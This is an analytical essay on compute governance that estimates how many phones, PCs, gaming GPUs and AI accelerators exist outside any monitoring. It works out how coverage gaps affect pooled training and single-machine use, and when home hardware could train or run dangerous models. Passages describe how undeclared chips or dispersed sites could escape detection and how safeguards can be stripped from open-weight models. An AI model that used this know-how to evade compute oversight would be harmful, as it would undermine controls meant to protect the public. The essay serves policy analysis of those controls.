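# Existing Unmonitored Computers and the Limits of Universal Compute Oversight

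## Why machines already sold are a problem for compute oversight

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware it needs. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes how governments already do some of this: the United States restricts China's access to the most powerful AI chips, and the European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Researchers have proposed going much further, with chips that report their location or stop working when their owner breaks an agreed rule.

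Most such proposals concern new chips and large data centres. Overseeing new chips looks tractable because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines for them, and that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. A government that wanted a monitoring function in every new AI chip could start with these firms, but they could do little about a graphics card that somebody bought last year. The card sits in a home computer, its owner does not have to report what it computes, and it has no function that would let an outsider find out. Billions of phones, PCs, graphics cards and servers are in the same position. Together with the working machines in drawers, warehouses and second-hand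 shops, they make up the installed base.

### Compute, chips and governance features

Engineers measure compute, or computing power, in two ways. They count the total work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the simple arithmetic on decimal numbers that makes up nearly all AI computation, and they measure a machine's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, does about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that, under realistic but optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would take about a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

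Training creates or changes a model. A developer feeds the model data and adjusts its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output improves. Inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) states that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train and only a few to run.

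The H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip for AI work in data centres. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen at about $500,000 in mid-2025. A consumer GPU is the graphics chip in a gaming PC. It was designed to draw images, but it can also train or run AI models, more slowly and with less memory than an H100. To add up different chips, analysts use the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. A gaming card with a tenth of the H100's speed counts as 0.1.

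H100-equivalents measure only speed, which overstates what consumer machines can do. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay, notes that small memories and slow connections make a collection of small chips far less useful than its raw speed suggests. Scher and colleagues accept the simplification because, they argue, speed matters more than any other single property of a chip. This seems fair for a data centre, but for ten thousand home computers on ordinary broadband, a total in H100-equivalents is better read as an upper limit on what they could do together.

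A governance feature is a function in hardware, firmware or system software that lets an outside party verify, report or limit what a device computes. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives examples such as chips that attest to their location, chips that need a regulator's cryptographic licence to operate, and chips that support verifiable claims about what they have computed.

### What makes compute governable, and what dispersal does to it

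Regulators are interested in hardware because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object in one place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute governable. Large-scale AI work is detectable, since it often takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Hardware is excludable, because a seller or a state can withhold it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can measure and report a chip's performance. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated in a few firms.

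Dispersal weakens some of the properties that oversight relies on more than others. The concentrated supply chain gives no control over chips that have already left it. Detectability is almost entirely lost too. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite surveillance at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a gaming PC uses far less. Excludability survives in principle, since a state can still confiscate hardware, but this is much harder than having one firm refuse a sale. Recovering a million graphics cards means identifying a million owners and dealing with each of them. Quantifiability is the least affected, because manufacturers publish the speed of each model and sales records can be used to estimate how many exist. These figures give an estimate of capacity but no information about use.

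Part of the gap in oversight is deliberate. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive compute governance could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they recommend excluding small-scale AI compute from it. They also concede that compute becomes less detectable and excludable as algorithms and hardware improve. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise restrict their analysis to AI accelerators and leave open whether consumer GPUs and ordinary processors could be used to break an agreement. Even for accelerators, they find that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, it remains feasible to keep monitored chips in compliance and steer new chips into monitored sites, but finding existing chips in hidden sites becomes intractable. Barnett also judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold and distributed.

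Some argue that the problem will shrink because production of AI chips is growing so quickly that machines sold before any agreement will soon be a small fraction of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues answer that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. Who is right depends on whether the danger comes from relative or absolute capabilities, a distinction Heim and colleagues draw. If the danger lies in having a better model than everyone else, old machines matter less each year, because developers with the newest data centres get further ahead. But a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, is no less dangerous on an old machine when new data centres are built elsewhere. Better models might help defenders, though Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would keep pace against something like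 a biological weapon. The worry about existing machines is therefore mostly about absolute capabilities, and readers who think only the most advanced models matter have much less reason to share it.

### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a treaty text, the MIRI draft agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities.

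FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a design for the chips themselves. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA. Each powerful AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), this processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer and enforce agreed limits.

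The third is AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Both countries would move their AI chips to audited sites. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the goal is for the United States to be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are at those sites.

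None of the three proposals starts with home computers. Scher and colleagues expect that "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous" if algorithms keep improving. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it morally undesirable to try, so they propose restricting AI research to keep the compute needed for dangerous AI from falling to what those computers can supply. Plan A also leaves existing phones and laptops alone. According to Astral Codex Ten, if production seems on track to reach about twice its present level, the plan's fallback is to cap consumer hardware or redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI.

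### Pooled training and single-machine use

Machines already sold could contribute to a catastrophe in two ways, and the two require very different levels of coverage to prevent. Coverage is the share of relevant machines that somebody monitors, disables or holds in a monitored place.

Pooled training is the use of many separate machines, linked over ordinary networks, to train one model. A group doing this outside any monitored data centre would need a time of roughly

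T = C / (e × U)

where C is the total FLOP that the model requires, U is the combined speed of the uncovered machines that the group can enlist, and e is the fraction of that speed left after delays and memory limits. If coverage rises from nothing to 90%, and the group's pool shrinks in proportion, U falls to a tenth and the run takes ten times as long. Partial coverage therefore helps, and each further step helps more. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the time again.

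For consumer devices, e is small. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used AI accelerators in different places rather than home computers. The essay also cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. If oversight covered 90% of those devices, a conspirator would have to enlist half to all of the rest, which nobody could do in secret.

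A more likely pool is accelerators that their owners bought before any agreement and never declared. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if a state already had the chips and spread a training run over many sites of 5,000 AI chips each, it could probably hide each site. Methods for training over slow links are also improving, and Barnett notes that frontier companies publish research on them. Each advance raises e and makes existing machines more dangerous without any change to the hardware.

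Single-machine use starts after the expensive training is done, perhaps lawfully and in a monitored data centre. The model's weights have then leaked, or its developer has released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a model of that size still takes a small cluster, but Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Whoever runs the model might also adapt it, for instance by training it a little further to remove its refusals. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

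High coverage protects much less against someone running a dangerous model on a single machine. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million machines could run such a model. Coverage of 99% would leave a million of them unmonitored, and a person who meant harm would need only one. That person would also seek out an unmonitored machine, second-hand if necessary, so the protection would be weaker than the percentage implies. Coverage like Plan A's 98.5%, which counts AI chips but not consumer devices, would protect well against pooled training but poorly against this kind of misuse.

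Some models become more capable when they run for longer on each problem. Barnett observes that if dangerous results required a great deal of such inference, it might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. The total amount of uncovered compute would then matter, much as it does for pooled training. For almost every machine to matter, a little inference would have to be enough to do serious harm. Efficiency gains make that more likely. In Barnett's example, compute-based governance probably becomes infeasible once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model from scratch.

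### A race between two rates

Whether oversight can include the installed base depends on how quickly governments can replace, alter, collect or find machines, and how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. By the formula above, 90% coverage makes a pooled training run take roughly ten times as long. If the compute requirement C falls threefold each year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, that advantage is gone in about two years. If it falls sixtyfold, the highest estimate, the advantage lasts about seven months. Partial coverage provides no comparable delay for single-machine use, so coverage has to be nearly complete by the time a dangerous model first fits on a machine that ordinary people own.

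*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* notes that delay also adds to the work, because every unmonitored machine sold in the meantime is one more that somebody must later replace or retrofit.

A government would first have to count the machines and their capacity, because a phone and a server pose very different risks, and then estimate when each kind becomes dangerous. It could use those dates to decide which machines to cover. It could then begin raising coverage by replacing old machines with monitored ones as they wear out. Where that is too slow, officials could add monitoring to machines already in use, or buy back, recall or confiscate them, and search for any that remain unmonitored. These measures take different lengths of time, and the government would have to compare their timelines with the fall in the compute requirement to tell which would finish soon enough to matter.

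## Counting the machines in use

The best public data cover AI accelerators, the smallest class by number and the most powerful. Only rough totals, estimated from yearly sales, are available for PCs, phones and graphics cards.

### AI accelerators

The main source is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research group compiles from financial reports, company disclosures and press coverage. It covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

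Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so estimates of the number of chips start from financial data. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes data-centre revenue, subtracts networking equipment and a small amount for software and cloud services, and uses average prices to convert the rest into a number of chips. It then weights each chip by its peak speed at 8-bit precision, a number format now common in AI work. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts Nvidia's newer GB200 as 2.53 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66.

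Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI chip sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten give the same total as 20.2 million "chips", but the figure almost certainly measures computing capacity, not the number of physical chips. Epoch AI counts 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips at that date and credits them with roughly 40% of the world's supply. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, they provide 8.6 million H100-equivalents, so their share is about 40% only if the 20.2 million total is also in H100-equivalents. If every other chip matched an H100, the physical count would be about 15 million, and it would be higher if many were weaker.

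The stock has grown a great deal since mid-2025, when it was 12 million H100-equivalents. About 4 million were added in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that growth rate, the stock reaches about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 and 39 million by the end of September. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and applying that to the mid-2025 stock also gives 31 million. Both estimates rely on the same sales data, so their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent. If the chips sold in 2026 average 2.5 H100-equivalents each, there are now about 23 million physical chips.

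Most of the database's 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central figure. For 40 million, this gives a range of 27 to 60 million. The database leaves out smaller designers and the earliest chips, and it does not subtract scrapped chips, though rapid growth keeps both errors small. It also counts chips at delivery, before anyone has installed them. At the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running. The rest were in warehouses, server factories or unfinished data centres, where an inspector who visited only working sites would miss them.

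### Who owns the accelerators, and where they are

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owning company. Chinese customers as a group owned another 1.12 million, and a mix of smaller known companies and unknown buyers owned the remaining 3.36 million. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

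"Traced" here means that each company's share has been estimated. Nobody outside the companies has a list of the 15.7 million chips. Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides this revenue using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It estimates Microsoft's share at about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and assigns Amazon and Google about 9% each in 2025, partly because there was no good evidence for treating them differently. These estimates are good enough to show who has the most computing power, but an inspector could not use them to determine whether a particular rack of chips was missing.

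The companies that own AI chips often rent them to others. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably more than a million, nearly all of them rented. The five developers with the most compute, which also include xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to other work, such as choosing advertisements, generating video or running open-weight models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a rented chip to the cloud company, so its figures do not change when a different customer rents the chip.

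The physical location of chips is even harder to establish. Customs records indicate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. In the ownership data, Chinese customers hold only about 5.5%. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, so the difference between them is not an estimate of smuggling. Smuggling is, however, one reason to distrust both. The ownership data exclude smuggled chips from China's total, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Customs records can also contradict each other. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those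 two years, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified facilities holding 15% of the total. That project looked only for large sites, and a state with access to company records could do much better, though it would have many places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s.

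### Consumer GPUs

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, simulates Chinese stockpiling of gaming cards through 2035. It concludes that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards in ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to roughly a third. The stockpile would provide at most about a fifth of the compute that China would likely get from its own AI chips, but it would still be enough to replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, quickly.

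That estimate covers only the cards one buyer could gather, and far more are in use. If manufacturers sell about 60 million separate graphics chips a year for desktops and laptops, and each stays in use for about five years, about 300 million are in use today. Both inputs are round assumptions, and the true figure could plausibly be between 200 and 400 million. A stockpile of 3 million cards would be only 1% of the total, too small to detect in a count this uncertain.

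Performance varies more than the count does. A recent mid-range card does about 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has 8 to 12 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The fastest gaming cards reach a third or more of an H100's speed, which fits IAPS's estimate that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than high-end consumer cards in 2025. The consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much, so they deliver three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar.

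Manufacturers know how many cards of each model they have sold, and shops have some record of the first buyer, but cards usually can't be traced after a resale. The model name may also no longer describe the card accurately. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops install larger memory chips in gaming cards and rebuild the cards to fit data-centre racks.

### PCs, phones, consoles and ordinary servers

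Market researchers estimate yearly shipments of these machines, but adding up shipments doesn't give the number in use, because buyers discard machines at different rates. The table gives round working figures, which are order-of-magnitude assumptions except in the first row.

| Class | In use | Sold per year | Typical memory | Who has records of where they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 23 million | 12 million | 80–190 GB | Cloud companies and other owners |
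| Consumer GPUs | 300 million | 60 million | 8 GB | Almost nobody after the first sale |
| PCs and laptops | 1.5 billion | 250 million | 8–16 GB | Employers, for work machines; Microsoft and Apple, roughly, through updates |
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 1.2 billion | 6–8 GB | Mobile networks |
| Game consoles | 200 million | 40 million | 8–16 GB | Console makers, when the machine is online |
| Ordinary servers | 80 million | 14 million | Hundreds of GB | The firms that run them |

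Phones are the most numerous class and also the easiest to locate. Each phone sends its identification number to the mobile network, and the operator knows which mast the phone is using. A desktop computer has no equivalent, because its internet provider sees a household connection that several machines may share.

All these figures omit machines in storage. Manufacturers have sold about 1.2 billion smartphones a year over the past decade, or about 12 billion in total. If 5 billion are in use, up to 7 billion are broken, recycled or in storage, and no one knows how many of those would still switch on. Stored phones add little to the compute available on an ordinary day, but someone who wanted an unrecorded phone could look for one among them.

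### Converting the stock into H100-equivalents

To convert a class, multiply the number of machines by the typical speed of one and divide by the speed of an H100:

H = N × s / 1,979

where N is the number of units, s is the peak speed of one unit in trillions of 8-bit operations a second, and H is the result in H100-equivalents. The figures in brackets are the low and high assumptions.

| Class | Units (N) | Speed of one unit (s) | H100-equivalents, millions |
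|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Taken directly from sales estimates | – | 40 (27–60) |
| Consumer GPUs | 300 million (200–400 million) | 100 (50–200) | 15 (5–40) |
| PCs and laptops | 1.5 billion (1.2–1.8 billion) | 5 (2–10) | 4 (1–9) |
| Smartphones | 5 billion (4–6 billion) | 5 (2–10) | 13 (4–30) |
| Game consoles | 200 million (150–300 million) | 20 (5–40) | 2 (0.4–6) |
| Ordinary servers | 80 million (60–100 million) | 40 (15–100) | 2 (0.5–5) |
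| Total | | | about 75 (38–150) |

The row for PCs and laptops includes only the main processor and any graphics or AI circuits built into it, to avoid counting graphics cards twice. The low end of the total is the sum of every row's low end, and the high end is the sum of every row's high end, so the true total is probably nearer the middle.

On these assumptions, machines outside the accelerator class have about 35 million H100-equivalents of capacity, a little under half of the total. If accelerator capacity were still at its late-2025 level of 20 million H100-equivalents, and the other figures were the same, their share would be nearly two thirds. Their share is falling quickly because accelerator capacity is growing fast, but their own capacity remains.

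Accelerators supply most of the world's AI computing capacity even though they use little of its advanced silicon. Epoch AI finds that AI products from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of advanced logic chip production in 2025, but over 90% of high-bandwidth memory. A phone's processor, by contrast, also has to run a camera, a screen and a radio, so only part of it does AI arithmetic.

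The estimates range most widely for speed, because a "typical" computer can mean very different machines. An old office laptop may do one or two trillion operations a second, while a new one with a dedicated AI circuit may do more than 40 trillion. A better survey of which computer models people own would narrow the estimate of the total more than a better count of machines would.

### Why the total misleads

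The conversion treats 20 mid-range gaming cards, or 400 phones, as equal to one H100. The first problem with this is that the cards' memory is split into small pieces. Twenty cards with 8 GB each have 160 GB in total, twice as much as an H100, but no single card can hold more than 8 GB. One of the terabyte-sized open models that Barnett describes would need 125 such cards just to hold it, and the cards would have to exchange data for every word they produced.

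H100-equivalents overstate an ordinary machine's value for pooled training, but they can understate what it can do alone with a small finished model. This is because memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, limits how fast the model runs. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a chip generally has to read all of the model's weights. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second, a mid-range gaming card about 300 and a phone about 50. With a 4 GB model, their upper limits are about 840, 75 and 12 tokens a second for a single conversation. The phone's limit is one seventieth of the H100's, although the phone counts as only one four-hundredth of an H100 in the conversion. An H100 recovers much of its advantage by serving many conversations at once, but a single user doesn't need that.

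Speed is an imperfect measure even among accelerators. Li's capacity figures include an index of how well chips run AI agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. The world's capacity grew 4.6-fold on that index in the same year that it grew 2.6-fold in raw speed.

Network links are the main obstacle to pooling home machines. Suppose two computers are training a model with 10 billion weights, and one must send the other a full set of updates, about 20 GB. This takes 27 minutes over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second. Two H100s in the same server need a few hundredths of a second. Engineers can reduce this obstacle by compressing the updates or sending them less often.

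Owners also use their machines or switch them off. A machine that is free for eight hours a day contributes a third of its rated capacity, before any loss to the network. A phone contributes less, because at full speed it soon gets hot and slows down. According to a rough calculation in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, 10,000 laptops could supply the compute to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, in a month, and 600,000 volunteers' laptops could supply it in a single night. The essay calls this infeasible in practice and includes it only to show how much computing is involved.

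Power also limits how many of these machines can run at once. Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 draws about 1,450 watts with its share of the server, and that a GB200 needs about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. Twenty gaming PCs at 250 watts each draw 5,000 watts. Running all 300 million gaming PCs at once would take 75 gigawatts, about the output of 75 large nuclear reactors. Power doesn't limit a person with one card, because the PC draws about as much at full load as it does during a game.

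### Control features the machines already have

No class of machine on the list came with a governance feature designed for AI, but several have security features that perform some of the same functions for other purposes. Phones have the most. Secure boot makes a phone check the manufacturer's digital signature on its system software before starting it. A protected key inside the phone also allows attestation, a cryptographic statement of what the device is and which software it is running. Banks use attestation to refuse tampered phones. Game consoles are stricter and normally run only programs that the console maker has approved.

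Most recent PCs contain a security chip that can attest to the software loaded at startup, and Windows 11 requires one. But the owner can usually turn off secure boot or install a different operating system, and many older PCs still in use either lack the chip or have it switched off. Business servers often have similar chips, along with controllers for remote management, but the firm that owns the server is in charge of them.

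Modern graphics cards check that their internal software comes from the manufacturer. Nvidia has also limited the AI performance of some consumer cards, which IAPS attributes to the incentive to sell businesses more expensive products. Nvidia's driver licence forbids using these cards in data centres. The performance limit works without monitoring, but Nvidia can enforce the licence only if it learns of a breach. The H100 accelerator can attest to its identity and internal software so that cloud customers can trust a rented machine.

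None of these features records how much AI training a device has done or reports it to an authority. They would help a government identify a device and check its software, but they are weakest on old PCs with old graphics cards.

### What a registry would need to record

Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. Asterisk's essay describes a basic registry that lists serial numbers and owners. Officials would update it whenever a chip changed hands and note which chips were damaged or retired. According to the essay, manufacturers already mark advanced AI chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove.

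Recording only a chip's owner would not be enough, because so much of the world's AI compute is rented. An entry would also need the site, the company operating the chip and any customer renting a large number of them. It should list the chip's speed, memory, links to other chips and working security features. Entries need to start the day chips leave the factory, or the count would miss the several million H100-equivalents awaiting installation at any time. Each entry also needs the date of the last physical check, because a record that nobody has confirmed for two years is weak evidence that the chip is still there.

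A registry also allows a simple check for missing chips:

M = P − D − R

where P is the number of chips produced, D the number verifiably destroyed, R the number registered and physically confirmed, and M the number unaccounted for. The result is only as good as P. With the public estimate of 27 to 60 million H100-equivalents, a hidden million would disappear in the error. Production records from the few firms that make the chips would reduce the uncertainty to something useful, at least for chips whose records survive.

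A list of everyone who owns a phone, PC or gaming card would have billions of entries and amount to a register of what people keep at home. Manufacturers could supply totals by model, year and country without naming customers, and those totals would give a government most of what it needs for planning. They would show how many machines of a given speed and memory exist, but would not help anyone find them.

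## Estimating when ordinary machines become dangerous

To work out when an old graphics card could become dangerous, a government would have to estimate how much compute a dangerous model needs today and how fast that requirement is falling. The first estimate depends on which models count as dangerous, which people disagree about. A convenient starting point is 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

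### How fast the compute requirement is falling

Under Barnett's range of threefold to sixtyfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months at the low end and every two months at the high end. Much of this spread exists because the researchers behind the figures measured different things.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses test scores to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls about sixfold a year. Most AI tests become too easy within months or years, so no single test covers a long period. The paper uses a statistical model to link tests through the AI models that were scored on more than one of them. This puts all the AI models on one scale, so the researchers can compare how much compute models from different years needed for the same score. Their estimate is higher than earlier ones but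 broadly consistent with them.

The sixtyfold figure comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft agreement, looked at how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones. A critic replying to the post argued that the result depends on a few models, chiefly Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many observers believe their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model of similar ability looks far more efficient.

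Catch-up is the right measure for home computers, since the worry is how soon someone could repeat a dangerous result with little compute. But a developer can remove a method's inefficiencies only once. A sixtyfold improvement each year for three years would cut the compute needed by a factor of 216,000, and a handful of inefficient models is weak evidence for that. More plausibly, the compute needed would fall sharply soon after the first dangerous model appears, then decline at something nearer the sixfold rate.

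Newer data suggest that progress is speeding up, but they are hard to turn into a rate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the evaluation group METR, fitted a trend to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

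Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when methods improve, so compute needs are not necessarily falling seven times faster. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then gained the benefits of two years of research and extra compute all at once. If so, part of the acceleration comes from a backlog that will run out. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little test data.

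Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网 reports from Anthropic's charts that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, and that o3's is barely lower at 0.902. Yet the three models score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many tests. Anyone using loss to predict when such abilities would reach cheaper hardware would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

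*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides a better starting level but no yearly rate. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that better algorithms have dominated recent gains in ability. This departs from the earlier trend reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), in which the training compute of frontier systems doubled about every six months for 13 years. Kaplan thinks a developer might now stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one training run.

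"Most" allows for exceptions, and these may be the models that matter. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more compute. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 needed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods found since then would cut this to about 10²⁶. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest 10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable estimate of the compute needed to reproduce the best public models of mid-2026.

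The rate itself may also be rising. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of this acceleration but found no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share at under half once growth in research compute is counted, which would mean that limiting research compute might slow progress. The 1.9 figure describes test scores rather than compute savings, but if savings sped up by the same factor, a sixfold yearly fall in required compute would become a thirtyfold one.

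### A year on one graphics card

Suppose a single GPU sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is roughly what one of the fastest gaming cards could manage if a third of its peak 16-bit speed went into useful work. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the card does 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 times more. If the requirement falls by a constant factor r each year, the time until the card can do the run in a year is

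years = ln(32,000) / ln(r)

This gives 9.4 years at threefold, 5.8 at sixfold and 2.5 at sixtyfold. The same formula works for larger collections of hardware. The row for sixteen H100s uses Scher and colleagues' calculation that such a cluster takes two years to do 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Hardware, running for a year | Shortfall from 10²⁶ FLOP | Years at 3× | Years at 6× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
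| One fast gaming GPU | 32,000 times | 9.4 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Eight fast gaming GPUs | 4,000 times | 7.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Sixteen H100s | 200 times | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 fast gaming GPUs | 32 times | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The date depends much more on the rate than on the starting point. If a dangerous model needs only 10²⁵ FLOP, the date for one card comes 1.3 years earlier at a sixfold annual rate. Raising the rate from threefold to sixtyfold a year brings the date forward by almost seven years.

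The calculation leaves out memory, which may be the tightest limit. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer must store the weight, the direction in which to adjust it and a running record of earlier adjustments. A card with 32 GB can therefore hold these values for about 2 billion weights, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many. The owner could move the rest to ordinary memory or a disk, but the card would then spend much of its time waiting for data. A method that reduced the number of operations but not the size of the model would not make training fit on one card.

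New cards will also improve. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in chip prices per unit of speed at 30% a year. If that holds for gaming cards, the same money buys about 1.4 times as much speed each year, and the sixfold date for new cards moves from 5.8 years to 4.8. Cards already in people's homes get no faster, so only the fall in the requirement brings their date closer.

Besides the final training run, developers need compute for experiments and for generating training data, which is why Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A person at home couldn't repeat that research on one card, but wouldn't need to if the full recipe were public, because copying it would take one run. If only the result were public, they would need many times more compute, and the dates in the table would be too early.

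It is also unlikely that anyone would wait nine years, or even three, to train a dangerous model from scratch at home if they could download one sooner.

### Running a finished model at home

A model that someone else has trained can become a danger on a home computer only if its weights are available and it fits on the machine.

A mid-2026 Astral Codex Ten essay forecast that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. According to the essay, the US government had temporarily banned Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic added safeguards. Users can strip such safeguards from an open-weight model. If the forecast is right, models of roughly that ability will be free to download sometime in 2027.

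Dangerous models will probably be too big for one graphics card at first. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, some 30 times the memory of a top gaming card and more than 100 times that of a mid-range card. Developers can shrink a model mainly by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it less precise, or by training a smaller model on the larger one's answers, which is called distillation. At 4 bits per weight, a 32 GB card holds about 50 billion weights and an 8 GB card about 12 billion, with some room left for the conversation.

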